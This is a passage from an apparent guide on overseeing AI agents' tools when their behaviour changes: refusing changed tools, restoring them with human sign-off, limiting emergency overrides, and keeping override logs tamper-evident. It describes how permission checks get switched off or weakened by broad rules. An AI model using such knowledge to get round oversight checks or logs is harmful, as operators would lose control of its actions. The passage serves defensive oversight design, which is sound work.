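If a weather lookup starts returning Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, an agent planning a picnic can switch to another approved forecast or continue with a warning that the units may be wrong. If the agent uses the forecast to decide whether to heat a greenhouse, one wrong answer could kill the plants, so the operator should treat the lookup as part of an action that can't be undone. If only the wording of an error message had changed, logging the change would be enough.

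When the description of a code repository tool's `private` option changes, as it did in version 1.4 of the GitHub server, the host can let the agent keep reading code but delay the creation of new repositories until someone has read the developers' explanation of the change. An hour's delay usually does little harm, while publishing code is hard to undo because a stranger may copy it within minutes. Going back to the recorded version would be a mistake here because it would make new repositories public by default again.

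Suppose a payment tool gains a new argument that selects the route a payment takes. If a supplier's invoice isn't due for ten days, the host should refuse payments until someone explains the change. The agent can still look up balances with a key that can't move money. If wages are due today, an employee should pay them through the bank's own website. In either case, nobody should repeat a timed-out payment before checking the bank's records, because it may have gone through. Similarly, Kim and Kang's gateway doesn't replay a call whose outcome is unknown or pass it to a successor.

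A hospital uses a tool to alert nurses when a blood test result is dangerously abnormal. The tool used to return "delivered" and now returns "accepted". This may be a harmless rewording, or the service may have stopped confirming that messages arrive. Refusing the call would be dangerous because a missed or long-delayed alert can't be undone. A duplicate alert, unlike a duplicate payment, does little harm, so the hospital should keep sending alerts through the tool and also telephone the ward until someone has confirmed that the tool's messages arrive. This can only be temporary, because staff would soon tire of constant duplicates.

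### Returning a refused tool to service

If there is no defined procedure for restoring a refused tool, the first person in a hurry will probably switch off the check. Someone responsible for the harm the tool could do should decide whether to restore it, not the agent or the tool's publisher. At the small firm, that person might be the administrator who first approved the accounting server. For a payment tool, requiring a second person to agree seems worth the extra time.

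ChatGPT has a version of this process for company workspaces. According to OpenAI, when an administrator refreshes a server's tool list, ChatGPT shows changes to existing actions side by side with the old text and leaves new actions switched off. Updating a public plugin takes longer. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, reported that ChatGPT still used the old version of a single tool description after it was edited. According to the reply, even this edit needs a new draft, another scan and another review.

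The person deciding whether to restore a tool after its behaviour has changed needs an explanation that matches the observed difference, and a repeat of the test that detected it. If the publisher never answers, it may still be possible to restore the tool with more limited access, such as read-only. The record should then state that the change remains unexplained.

The operator also has to update the reference, or the same alarm will go off the next day. It's safest to replace only the parts that someone has checked. For example, once bank statements have confirmed the six changed answers among the firm's twenty test invoices, the firm should save those six and keep the other fourteen as they were. If it recorded all twenty again, a new error in one of the fourteen would become part of the reference. The firm should also keep the old answers, with the date, the reason for the change and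 the name of the person who accepted it.

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends requiring a documented justification and sign-off for production changes to agents' own settings, and alerting people to any difference that no approved change explains. If the same rule is applied to tools, accepting one repair doesn't silence alerts about anything else in the same release.

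**Emergency overrides** need tighter limits because people forget to remove them. AWS's list of causes of drift includes a safeguard changed during an incident and an experimental override that nobody reverted. Exceptions also tend to be broad. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt, and Anthropic found that many of these rules would allow almost anything.

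An override should cover one tool and one kind of call, and expire after a few hours. A payment override should also have a maximum amount. Whoever authorises an override should give a reason, and someone else should review the affected calls the next working day. An operator can rule out overrides for the worst actions. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, that mode's reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

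The log should record an override as an override, not as a passed check. Metere's software writes its decisions to a log in which each entry depends cryptographically on the one before, so deleting or backdating an entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild it from the beginning, so the operator should keep a copy where the people who can authorise overrides can't edit it.
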